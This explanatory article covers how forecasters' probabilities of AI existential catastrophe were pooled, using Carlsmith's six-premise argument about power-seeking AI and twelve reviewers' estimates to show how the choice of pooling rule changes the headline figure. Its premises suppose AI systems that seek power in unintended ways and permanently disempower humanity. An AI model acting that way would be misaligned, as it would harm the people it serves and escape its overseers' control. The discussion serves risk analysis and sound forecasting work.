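# How AI catastrophe estimates from several forecasters were combined, and how much the method changed the result

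## The six-premise argument and the ways of pooling probabilities

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, for instance by killing everyone or by leaving the survivors with no power over their own future. People who worry that advanced AI might cause one have often tried to estimate the probability, which the field calls P(doom). Each estimate is one person's considered but subjective judgment, because the event has never happened and there are no past frequencies to calculate from. Even informed people's estimates differ widely.

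Between 2021 and 2023, several projects collected such probabilities from groups of people and pooled them. Pooling means combining several forecasters' probabilities for the same event into one. The pooled figure that a project reports, or is remembered for, is its headline number. This number depends on both what the forecasters believed and how their answers were combined. The pooling method can make a large difference when the answers lie far apart and most of them are small.

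Some projects asked directly for the probability of catastrophe. Others asked about a series of steps that would together lead to it. Several of these took their steps from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

### Why split the question

Carlsmith offered numbers mainly to aid communication. "Significant risk" can mean almost anything, so two people can use the phrase without discovering that they disagree. If they give probabilities instead, they can see whether they disagree, and a probability for each step lets them see where. Suppose two readers each put the risk at 5%, one because powerful AI seems far off and the other because it seems close but easy to control. News of faster progress should alarm the first reader much more than the second, but nobody could tell that from their overall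 estimates. Splitting the argument into steps also lets readers change one part and keep the rest. Carlsmith invited readers with different expectations about the pace of AI to use their own number for that step.

He acknowledged that the premises are too loosely worded for a betting market, and that two people who disagree about one may be interpreting it differently. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

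### The six premises

The argument concerns what will happen by 2070, a date Carlsmith chose because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see it. It is about what he called APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and their models of the world accurately represent what would result from gaining and keeping power over people.

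Each premise after the first assumes that all the earlier ones are true. A premise probability is the probability a forecaster gives to one premise on that assumption. The table below shows Carlsmith's own premise probabilities from 2021, and its last column shows the product of the probabilities up to that point.

| Premise | Claim | Assumes | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
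| Timelines | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | Nothing earlier | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | Timelines | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, yet still look attractive to deploy | Timelines and Incentives | 40% | 20.8% |
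| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | The three premises above | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | The four premises above | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | The five premises above | 95% | 5.1% |

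The last entry, which he rounded to 5%, is the overall probability: the probability that the whole chain comes true and ends in catastrophe. The multiplication follows the chain rule of probability,

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5),

where the upright bar means "given". The rule is exact, and it does not require the premises to be independent of one another. It does require each answer to be a genuinely conditional one. The 40% for Disempowerment, for example, is the chance that humanity loses control once AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, a situation that Carlsmith gave only a 13.5% chance of arising.

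Each figure depends heavily on his judgement. He based Timelines on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by research at Open Philanthropy and by expert opinion. He thought Incentives likely because planning and strategic awareness should help with many tasks that people want done, but he left a 20% chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems would do those tasks instead. He found Alignment difficulty harder to estimate. He expected it to be very hard to build a useful system that would not seek power under any circumstances, but the premise covers only the circumstances a deployed system would meet, and testing might expose many of the bad systems before deployment.

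He went back up to 65% for High-impact failures, because the earlier premises already assume that unsafe but tempting systems are within reach. He didn't go higher partly because "warning shots", or smaller accidents, might provoke a response in time. He gave the disempowerment of everyone 40% because it is far more extreme than a trillion dollars of damage, which he estimated to be about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He had not thought very much about Catastrophe.

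### How firm the 5% was

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall probability had risen above 10%, but gave no new premise probabilities. He explained part of the change in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Dividing his original 5% by the 65% he gave Timelines leaves about 8%, so he had in effect predicted that once APS systems existed, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would avoid catastrophe. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He left open how much new evidence had also contributed to the change, but said the old number had been wrong. He had checked the product of his premise probabilities against his judgement of the situation as a whole, and he trusted that judgement more.

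Even in 2021, when Carlsmith's estimate was 5%, he got about 1% using low-end figures for every premise and about 40% using high-end figures. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Much of this variation comes from multiplying the premises' probabilities, which compounds small differences. *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a plain-language summary of the report, assigns the same six premises probabilities of 75%, 90%, 55%, 85%, 50% and 90%. Each is within 20 percentage points of Carlsmith's figure, but their product is about 14%, nearly three times his estimate.

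Long chains of premises may also produce estimates that are too low. People find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true, so they may underestimate the probability of the later ones. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every additional premise lowers the product. Critics, following the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, call this alleged tendency the multiple-stage fallacy.

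A small simulation in *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk* incidentally shows how the number of premises affects the result. It draws six probabilities at random between 10% and 90% and multiplies them, many thousands of times. The average product is between 1% and 2% (the exact expectation is one half to the sixth power, or 1.6%). With three premises, the average would be 12.5%. A forecaster with no opinion can therefore look relaxed or fairly worried, depending on how many premises the argument is divided into.

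Carlsmith knew of the problem and tried a shorter version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is 4.6%, which again rounds to 5%. He did not claim much for this agreement, because by then he was used to thinking in six premises. He also pointed out that a short chain can mislead too, by hiding how many separate things have to happen. In another version, he reversed the argument and asked at each step for the probability that things go well.

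The conclusion can also come true when a premise is false. For example, somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore regarded the product of the premises' probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point and requires anyone who calculates a total from one specified catastrophe to add the probability of existential outcomes that bypass it, or to state explicitly that they assume this probability is zero.

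Other ways of splitting the question build in more than one route from the start. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses four probabilities: p₁ that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over, and p₃ and p₄ for two ways in which the takeover can end badly. Humanity escapes a takeover only if the AI is well aligned and also corrigible, meaning open to correction. The overall probability is therefore a sum,

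p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

With every probability set to 50%, this gives about 19%, compared with 1.6% for six premises at 50% each. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) instead classifies the ways humanity might survive and derives rough estimates of P(doom) from them. Eli Lifland had asked for something similar in his review of Carlsmith's report. He thought that framing the chain around avoiding catastrophe, rather than reaching a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely, might bias the author, reviewers and readers towards low numbers. How the question is split up therefore affects the headline estimate before any forecasts are pooled, though these examples don't show which split is best.

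### Three pooling rules

Suppose three forecasters give probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50% for the same event. The exercises used three simple rules to combine such estimates into one.

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by their number: 61% divided by 3, or 20.3%.

The median is the middle value when the probabilities are sorted, which here is 10%. With an even number of forecasters, it is usually the value halfway between the middle two.

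The geometric mean of odds method first converts each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), so the three answers become 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Their product is 1/891, and its cube root (with n forecasters, the nth root) is about 1/9.62. These odds convert back to a probability of 1/(1 + 9.62), or 9.4%.

*Opinion Pooling* (2024), Elkin and Pettigrew's philosophical survey of such rules, describes an equivalent way to calculate the geometric mean of odds for a yes-or-no question. This method takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for the event and the geometric mean of the probabilities against it, then rescales the two results so that they sum to 1. In the survey's running example, three epidemiologists put the chance that polio will be eradicated by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The arithmetic mean is 50% and the rescaled geometric mean is about 49%, so the choice between the two means hardly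 matters for moderate answers like these, although the median is 60%. But in the example with 1%, 10% and 50%, the arithmetic mean is more than double the geometric mean of odds, and forecasts of AI catastrophe tend to look more like that example.

Changing one answer at a time shows how the rules behave.

| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 10% | 9.4% |
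| 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 33.7% | 10% | 17.8% |
| 0%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean rises sharply with one very high answer but barely registers whether a low answer is 1%, 0.01% or exactly zero. The median depends only on which side of the middle an answer falls, so an extreme answer has no more effect than a mild one on the same side, and a zero is simply another low answer. The geometric mean of odds responds to extremes in both directions, and a single zero forces the result to zero whatever everyone else believes. (An answer of 100% forces it to 100%, and a group containing both has no geometric mean of odds at all.)

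*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2014) gives one reason to distrust the arithmetic mean near the ends of the probability scale. The scale is compressed there, so random error tends to push the average towards 50%. Someone whose considered view is 1% can err upwards by many points but downwards by at most one. The median avoids this effect, and arguably so does the geometric mean of odds, which is equivalent to averaging the log odds. How far the argument applies to AI forecasts depends on whether a forecaster who gives 50% really disagrees with the others or shares their view and reports it with error. Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no single strategy works for every occasion.

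### The choices every exercise had to make

The pooling rule was one of several choices, and it came after the choice of whom to include. Carlsmith warned that the people he discussed AI risk with most were heavily selected for being concerned about it, as he was himself. A panel drawn from such people will differ from a panel of outsiders, whatever the pooling rule. Leaving a forecaster out is the same as giving them zero weight. When Elkin and Pettigrew give the most optimistic of their epidemiologists half the weight of each colleague, because she does not work directly on polio, the arithmetic mean falls from 50% to 46%. Leaving her out would lower it to 40%.

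Where forecasters had answered premise by premise, there was also a choice about when to pool. Pool-then-multiply pools the forecasters' probabilities for each premise, then multiplies the pooled figures. Multiply-then-pool multiplies each forecaster's own probabilities, then pools the products. The two orders can give different results from the same answers.

Many forecasters, if asked, will also state an overall probability directly, and it may not match the product of their premises. Carlsmith got 5% by multiplication, and 6% or 7% once he had allowed for routes outside the chain. The product has the advantage that anyone can trace it back to the steps and dispute them. A directly stated number can include the omitted routes and correct for a suspected bias in the chain, but the forecaster may also have overlooked how many things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. An outsider can't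 tell whether the number reflects those corrections or that oversight.

Anyone pooling the estimates also has to deal with missing answers and zeros. A forecaster who is sure that APS systems will not arrive by 2070 may see no point in estimating what would happen if they did, and one who rejects the wording of a premise may leave it blank. The person pooling can drop such forecasters entirely, use the answers they gave, or fill the gaps with guesses.

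The geometric mean of odds also requires a decision about how to treat a forecast of 0%. In the earlier group of 0%, 10% and 50%, keeping the zero gives a pooled figure of 0%. Replacing it with 0.1%, on the theory that nobody is really certain, gives 4.6%, while replacing it with 0.001% gives 1.0%. Dropping the forecaster gives 25%. A questionnaire that accepts only whole percentages makes the problem worse, because a person who believes 0.3% may have to enter zero.

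## Why the order of pooling and multiplying changes the answer

The difference between pool-then-multiply and multiply-then-pool is easiest to see in a chain of two premises. Suppose there are n forecasters, and forecaster i assigns probability aᵢ to the first premise and probability bᵢ to the second, assuming the first is true. Forecaster i's overall probability is then aᵢbᵢ.

### Arithmetic means and covariance

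Let A be the arithmetic mean of the aᵢ, and B the arithmetic mean of the bᵢ. Pool-then-multiply gives AB, and multiply-then-pool gives the mean of the products aᵢbᵢ. The difference is

mean(aᵢbᵢ) − AB = mean((aᵢ − A)(bᵢ − B)).

Multiplying out the brackets on the right confirms this. The four terms average to mean(aᵢbᵢ), −AB, −AB and +AB, which add up to the expression on the left. The right-hand side is the covariance of the two premise probabilities across forecasters (dividing by n rather than n − 1). It is positive if forecasters who give high answers to one premise tend to give high answers to the other, and negative if they tend to give low answers. If all forecasters give the same probability for either premise, the covariance is zero and the order makes no difference.

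Two invented panels illustrate positive and negative covariance. In the high-low panel, one forecaster gives 90% to both premises and the other gives 10% to both. Each premise has a mean of 50%, so pool-then-multiply gives 25%. But the forecasters' overall probabilities are 81% and 1%, so multiply-then-pool gives 41%. In the crossed panel, one forecaster gives 90% to the first premise and 10% to the second, and the other does the reverse. The premise means are still 50%, so pool-then-multiply still gives 25%, but both forecasters have an overall probability of 9%, so multiply-then-pool gives 9%. The covariance is 0.16 in the high-low panel and −0.16 in the crossed one.

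This covariance is between forecasters' answers, not between events in the world. Even if each forecaster conditions perfectly on the earlier premises, so that the chain rule holds exactly for their own estimates, the two orders will still give different results.

The gap can grow quickly as premises are added. Each new premise adds a covariance between the forecasters' running products and their answers to that premise. If the high-low forecasters answer 90% and 10% throughout a six-premise chain, pool-then-multiply gives 1.6% and multiply-then-pool gives 26.6%. Milder disagreement still matters, since answers of 70% and 30% throughout give 1.6% and 5.9%, respectively.

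With three or more premises, the order of pooling and multiplying can change the answer even when no two premises are correlated across forecasters. For example, if four forecasters answer (90%, 90%, 90%), (90%, 10%, 10%), (10%, 90%, 10%) and (10%, 10%, 90%), every pair of premises is uncorrelated. Averaging each premise and then multiplying gives 12.5%, while multiplying each forecaster's answers and then averaging gives 18.9%.

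### Medians

The median follows no such rule. Suppose three forecasters consider three premises, and each gives 10% to a different premise and 90% to the other two. Each forecaster's own product is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8%, so multiplying first and then taking the median gives 8%. But the median for every premise is 90%, so taking the medians first and then multiplying gives 73%, which makes the conclusion look probable even though all three forecasters consider it unlikely.

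In voting theory, a yes-or-no version of this problem is called the doctrinal paradox. For example, a committee of three should grant tenure only if a candidate is good at both teaching and research. One member thinks the candidate is good at both, another only at teaching, and the third only at research. Two of the three members accept each premise, but only one supports tenure. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) uses the paradox to illustrate two procedures. The premise-based procedure, the counterpart of pool-then-multiply, takes a majority vote on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results. The conclusion-based procedure, the counterpart of multiply-then-pool, takes a vote on the conclusion alone.

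The gap between medians can also go the other way. Let three forecasters answer two premises with (90%, 20%), (20%, 90%) and (20%, 20%). Both premises have a median of 20%, so pool-then-multiply gives 4%. The forecasters' products are 18%, 18% and 4%, so multiply-then-pool gives 18%. The covariance between premises is negative in both of these median examples, so its sign does not reveal which order will give the higher median. (With arithmetic means, multiply-then-pool gives the lower figure in both.)

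If an odd number of forecasters rank the same way on every premise, the median must be the same whether we pool or multiply first, because the same person is in the middle on each premise and on the product. For example, a panel that answers (90%, 90%), (50%, 50%) and (10%, 10%) has a median of 25% either way. For the arithmetic mean, pooling first gives 25% and multiplying first gives 36%. A consistent split between worried and unworried people therefore makes the arithmetic mean depend on the order of the two steps, but doesn't affect whether the medians agree.

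### Geometric means

The geometric mean of plain probabilities, without any conversion to odds, gives the same result in either order. For two premises,

(a₁b₁ × … × aₙbₙ)^(1/n) = (a₁ × … × aₙ)^(1/n) × (b₁ × … × bₙ)^(1/n),

because the factors can be multiplied in any order. The same holds for a chain of any length. Both the high-low panel and the crossed panel have a geometric mean of 30% on each premise, and 9% overall.

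However, probabilities pooled by the geometric mean may not add up to 100%. If two people give 90% and 10% to an event, the geometric mean is 30% for its happening and 30% for its not happening. The geometric mean of odds rescales these figures to 50% each, but the rescaling makes the order of pooling and multiplying matter again.

| Rule | Pool-then-multiply, either panel | Multiply-then-pool, high-low panel | Multiply-then-pool, crossed panel |
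|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 25% | 41% | 9% |
| Geometric mean of plain probabilities | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25% | 17% | 9% |

With the geometric mean of odds, multiply-then-pool gives the lower figure for both panels, and this follows from a standard inequality. Let r = (1 − a)/a and s = (1 − b)/b be one forecaster's odds *against* the two premises. Since 1/(ab) = (1 + r)(1 + s), the odds against the whole chain are r + s + rs. Multiply-then-pool takes the geometric mean of these sums across forecasters. Pool-then-multiply takes the geometric means of r and s first and puts them into the same formula. The geometric mean of a set of sums is at least the sum of the separate geometric means, so multiply-then-pool gives odds against the chain that are at least as high, and a probability at least as low. The same argument works for any number of premises, and the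 two orders agree only if all the forecasters give identical answers.

The pooling rule can therefore determine whether multiplying first raises or lowers the result. For the forecasters who answer 90% and 10% on all six premises, pooling first gives 1.6% with either the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean of odds. Multiplying first raises that to 26.6% with the arithmetic mean and lowers it to 0.1% with the geometric mean of odds. These last two estimates use the same twelve answers but differ by a factor of about 250.

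### Recombination

Recombination builds artificial forecasters by drawing each premise probability from a randomly chosen respondent, as Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, did with a survey of 42 people. The arithmetic mean over every possible artificial forecaster equals the product of the arithmetic means of the premises. With two premises there are n² ways to pair an answer to the first with an answer to the second, and the average of their products is

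(1/n²) × (sum over all i and j of aᵢbⱼ) = (1/n)(a₁ + … + aₙ) × (1/n)(b₁ + … + bₙ) = AB.

The double sum factorises because every aᵢ appears once with every bⱼ. With six premises there are n⁶ combinations, and the sum factorises in the same way. A simulation that draws a few thousand artificial forecasters only approximates this product, so anyone who wants the arithmetic mean can calculate it directly.

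Recombination removes the covariance because it keeps the whole range of answers to each premise but discards each person's tendency to be high or low throughout. The high-low panel and the crossed panel, whose members disagree in opposite ways, produce the same four artificial forecasters, with overall probabilities of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, and a mean of 25%. In the six-premise version, half of the real high-low panel has an overall probability of 53%, but only one in 64 of the artificial forecasters does.

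The identity also provides an easy way to check whether discarding the relationship between people's answers changed the result. If answers to different premises are unrelated across people, the artificial and real forecasters will have about the same average overall probability. A large gap between the two averages means that the relationship mattered.

Blank answers complicate the comparison. Suppose two forecasters each give 80% to the first premise and 50% to the second, while a third gives 20% to the first and leaves the second blank. Pooling all the available answers and then multiplying gives 60% × 50%, or 30%. Multiplying first gives 40%, because only the first two forecasters have a product and both products are 40%. The covariance between those two forecasters' answers is zero, so the whole 10-point gap comes from dropping the third forecaster.

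The geometric mean of odds has no such shortcut. Applied to the four artificial forecasters, it gives 12.5%. This differs from the 25% produced by pooling first and then multiplying, and from the 17% and 9% produced when the members of the two real panels multiply first.

### The case for multiplying first

Multiply-then-pool treats each forecaster as having a coherent view of the whole chain. Suppose that one member of the high-low panel has the right picture of AI, the other has the wrong one, and each is equally likely to be right. The probability of catastrophe is then the average of their overall probabilities, 41%. The first premise has a probability of 50%, but if it turns out to be true, that is evidence for the worried forecaster's picture, and the weight on that forecaster rises from 50% to 90%. The probability of the second premise then becomes 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%, or 82%. Pool-then-multiply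 uses 50% for the second premise, which ignores the evidence the first premise provides about which forecaster is right.

Forecasters may also have different situations in mind when they answer a conditional question. Someone who expects APS systems (the powerful planning systems in Carlsmith's argument) within ten years may imagine different machines from someone who expects them in the 2060s. Each person's answers to the later premises therefore belong with their own answers to the earlier ones, but pooling by premise mixes answers from different people.

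Loose wording makes the problem worse. Suppose one reader interprets Alignment difficulty broadly and gives it 80%, then gives High-impact failures 30%. Another interprets it narrowly and gives 30%, then 80%. Both put the two steps together at 24% and differ only about where one step ends and the next begins. Pool-then-multiply averages each step to 55% and gives 55% × 55%, or about 30%, which is higher than either reader's estimate.

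A more basic defect of pooling by premise is that the result depends on the order of the questions. Pennock and Wellman (2013) show this in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* with a two-person example. One person gives 20% to an event and 40% to a second event if the first happens. The other gives 80% and 80%. Averaging each step and multiplying gives 50% × 60%, or 30%, for both events. If the same people, with the same beliefs, are asked about the second event first and then about the first event given the second, the averages are 63% and about 53%, and the product is 33%. Averaging their overall probabilities for both events, 8% and 64%, gives 36% in either order.

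They also prove that a more sophisticated rule would not fix this. Any rule that pools each conditional step separately, depends only on the forecasters' underlying beliefs, and returns a unanimous opinion unchanged must copy one member of the group. The geometric mean of plain probabilities avoids this result only because its output is not a proper probability distribution. A figure that changes with the order of the questions reflects more than the group's beliefs, although Carlsmith's premises have a natural order and nobody is likely to ask them backwards.

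### The case for pooling first

The argument from competing pictures loses its force if the forecasters are making noisy estimates of the same thing. Suppose both premises deserve 50%, and the members of the high-low panel have erred by 40 points in opposite directions. The right answer is then 25%, but multiplying first gives 41% because each person's errors on the two premises compound. Adding more forecasters with the same pattern of errors would not help. Pooling first lets the errors on each premise cancel before the multiplication. Even if people's errors on different premises are unrelated, pooling first has a modest advantage in a small panel. With n forecasters and two premises, it averages over all n² pairings of their estimates, instead of only the n pairings in which both estimates come from the same person.

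The more accurate assumption probably varies from panel to panel. A general habit of giving high numbers seems like noise, while a belief that AI progress will be fast, which affects several premises at once, seems more like a real view about the world. Both produce the same covariance, so we can't tell them apart from the answers alone.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, make a general case for pooling on premises. People often judge a complex event by considering its parts, so their opinion of the whole follows from their opinions of the parts and adds no information about them. A group that wants to act as a single rational agent might reason the same way, by settling the premises and then drawing the conclusion. Dietrich and List add that agreement on a conclusion can be "spurious" if people reach it on incompatible grounds. In the crossed panel,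 for example, both members say 9% but disagree sharply about both premises. If there is reason to trust the average on each premise, their agreement on 9% is weak evidence for that figure. If one of the two is right about both premises, however, the answer is 9%.

Their argument needs some adjustment before it applies to AI forecasts. Their premises are events such as rain and heat, and the group's probability of both may also draw on a pooled estimate of how the two are correlated. Carlsmith's later premises are conditional on the earlier ones, so each person's answers already include the dependence between premises. But those answers leave out what we would learn about whose answers to trust if an earlier premise turned out to be true.

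Pooling first also lets a reader give forecasters more weight on the subjects they know. An economist might count for more on Incentives and a machine-learning researcher for more on Alignment difficulty. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014), a survey of the field, warns that weights which differ between events generally produce inconsistent probabilities. A chain of conditional premises avoids this problem, because any set of probabilities for its steps is consistent. In the crossed panel, a reader who trusted each forecaster only on the premise to which they gave 90% would get 81%, and one who trusted each only on the other premise would get 1%. Neither adjustment is possible once each person's answers have been multiplied together.

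Arithmetic averaging of whole views can also make events correlated in the pooled opinion when every forecaster considers them independent. In another of Pennock and Wellman's examples, one person gives 50% to each of two events, the other gives 80% and 60%, and both consider the events independent. The average probability that both happen is 36.5%, but multiplying the average probabilities of the two events gives 35.75%, so the pooled opinion treats them as slightly correlated. Dietrich and List doubt that a pooling rule should preserve every independence the forecasters agree on, since some are accidental. They think it more plausible to preserve those that reflect the causal structure of the situation.

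Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, compare yes-or-no votes on the premises of an argument with votes directly on its conclusion. They start from Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided that its members judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. They find that voting on the premises is clearly better at reaching the right conclusion for the right reasons. If only the conclusion matters, voting on the premises is still usually better, but voting directly on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable. This offers some support for pooling before multiplying, though probabilities are not votes and AI catastrophe forecasters often draw on the same few arguments.

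The order also affects what readers can do with the result. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* points out that the conclusion-based procedure leaves the group without a position on the premises. Likewise, an average of overall probabilities contains no separate Timelines estimate for a reader who disagrees to replace. Publishing the mean for each premise alongside it does not solve this, because the product of those means will not usually equal the headline number.

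Neither order accounts for how much evidence the forecasters share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone flips a coin drawn at random, and it lands heads. An observer should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. If two observers both say 2/3 because they watched the same flip, the best pooled answer is 2/3. If they watched separate flips of that coin, the best pooled answer is 4/5, which is higher than either forecast, so no average of the two could produce it. The same could happen at every premise of a chain. Forecasters who have all read the same report are probably closer to the observers who watched the same flip.

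## Twelve written reviews of the six-premise report

Open Philanthropy asked people from several backgrounds to read a draft of Carlsmith's report and give their own probability for each premise. Carlsmith published the first ten reviews, most with his replies, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* in December 2021. He added Eli Lifland's in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in the same format.

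Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers. Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares worked on AI risk or forecasting. Leopold Aschenbrenner described himself as less steeped in the AI debate. The two anonymous reviewers were a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a reader asked why the list of reviewers included so few mainstream machine-learning researchers. The organisers replied that they had approached some reviewers because they expected them to be more pessimistic or more optimistic than the report, and wanted the best objections from both sides. Other reviewers came through a note to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. This is a sensible way to find objections, but the reviewers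 are not a sample of any larger group, and any average of their estimates depends on how many people the organisers invited from each side.

### What the reviewers answered

The questionnaire, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, went through the premises in order and restated the earlier ones each time. It asked only for "a loose sense" of each probability. Near the end, it listed Carlsmith's six probabilities and his overall estimate of 5%, then asked for the reviewer's own probability of catastrophe from scenarios in which all six premises hold.

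Reviewers knew Carlsmith's numbers before giving their own. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, accepted three of Carlsmith's six estimates unchanged. Of the eleven reviewers who gave a figure for the Incentives premise, four matched Carlsmith's 80% exactly. One reader who posted an estimate in the comments admitted to having "hopelessly anchored on almost everything" but still ended up at about 50%.

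The table gives the published answers, which date from 2021 except for the late additions by Lifland and Levinstein. The product column is a new calculation.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.52% | 0.5% |
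| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.41% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Soares | 85% | – | 95%, given Timelines only | 95% for the last three steps together | – | – | – | >77% |
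| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | <0.001% |

Carlsmith's post gives no mean, median or other pooled figure for these twelve people. Its only pooled numbers are medians from a separate panel of 21 superforecasters, which he added in October 2023. Readers who want a single figure for the written reviews have to choose their own way to combine the estimates.

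### Where the spread comes from

Soares's overall probability is nearly four million times Thorstad's. Among reviewers who answered every premise, Kokotajlo's probabilities have the highest product, about two million times Thorstad's. Most of that ratio comes from Alignment difficulty, where Kokotajlo's probability is 750 times Thorstad's, and Disempowerment, where it is 190 times Thorstad's. The two reviewers differ by a factor of 4.5 on Incentives and 3 on High-impact failures, and almost agree on Timelines and Catastrophe. Thorstad wanted a stronger argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for so many different goals that capable AI systems will tend to seek it. He also doubted that humanity would lose power permanently.

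Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel each arrived at about 0.5% without giving any premise less than 15%. Both thought APS systems would probably not arrive by 2070. Aschenbrenner also expected competing AI systems, armed forces and control over computing hardware to stop a dangerous system before it took over. Garfinkel gave his lowest figure to Alignment difficulty. He found it hard to see how a training process that consistently penalised coercion and violence would produce a system that conquers the world.

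Wallace and Anonymous 1 both gave an overall probability of 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070 but dangerous if they came. Dividing his 2% by his 10% for Timelines gives a 20% probability of catastrophe if the Timelines premise is true. Anonymous 1 gave Timelines 90% but expected early accidents and corrections to prevent serious failures, and the same division gives about 2%.

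The reviewers disagree partly about where one premise ends and the next begins. Aschenbrenner counted mostly catastrophic kinds of disempowerment under Disempowerment, then gave Catastrophe 50%. He noted that he would have put Catastrophe lower if he had also counted milder kinds. Garfinkel said in his questionnaire answers that he would rather skip High-impact failures and estimate disempowerment directly, because he could not tell what a trillion dollars of damage would look like. Averages for these premises therefore combine answers to slightly different questions.

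### Pooling the complete answers

In the published table, nine reviewers have a figure for each of the six premises. Soares (2021) could be counted as a tenth, though the table omits his six-premise figures. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he mainly answered Carlsmith's three-premise version, but he also gave quick figures for the six-premise one, rounded to the nearest 5%: 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%.

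The pooled figures below are new calculations from the reviewers' answers, and neither Carlsmith nor Open Philanthropy endorsed them.

| Method | Nine reviewers | Without Thorstad | Nine plus Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, pool-then-multiply | 5.6% | 7.8% | 7.6% |
| Arithmetic mean, multiply-then-pool | 11.2% | 12.6% | 17.0% |
| Median, pool-then-multiply | 9.6% | 10.9% | 12.8% |
| Median, multiply-then-pool | 3.5% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
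| Geometric mean of odds, pool-then-multiply | 4.6% | 10.1% | 11.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds, multiply-then-pool | 1.35% | 5.2% | 2.2% |

The same 54 answers from nine reviewers can give a combined estimate anywhere from 1.35% to 11.2%, a factor of about eight, depending on the method. Without making an arithmetical mistake, someone could report that the reviewers broadly agreed with Carlsmith's 5%, or that they thought the risk was twice as high or a quarter as high.

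Multiplying each reviewer's answers together before averaging doubles the arithmetic mean, because reviewers who gave high answers to one premise tended to give high answers to others. The correlation between answers on Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment is 0.91, or 0.86 without Thorstad. Kokotajlo and Lifland together contribute 8.2 of the 11.2 percentage points.

Multiplying first has the opposite effect on the median. Most reviewers thought at least one premise was probably false, but they doubted different ones. For instance, Anonymous 1 gave High-impact failures 10%, while Garfinkel gave Alignment difficulty 15%. Taking the median of each premise discards these low answers and gives a product of 9.6%, which is higher than the products of six of the nine reviewers.

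The geometric mean of odds depends heavily on Thorstad's very low estimate. Leaving it out raises the multiply-then-pool figure from 1.35% to 5.2%. If he had said 0.02%, a thousand times his actual answer, the pooled figure would be 2.9%, while the arithmetic mean would rise by about 0.002 percentage points.

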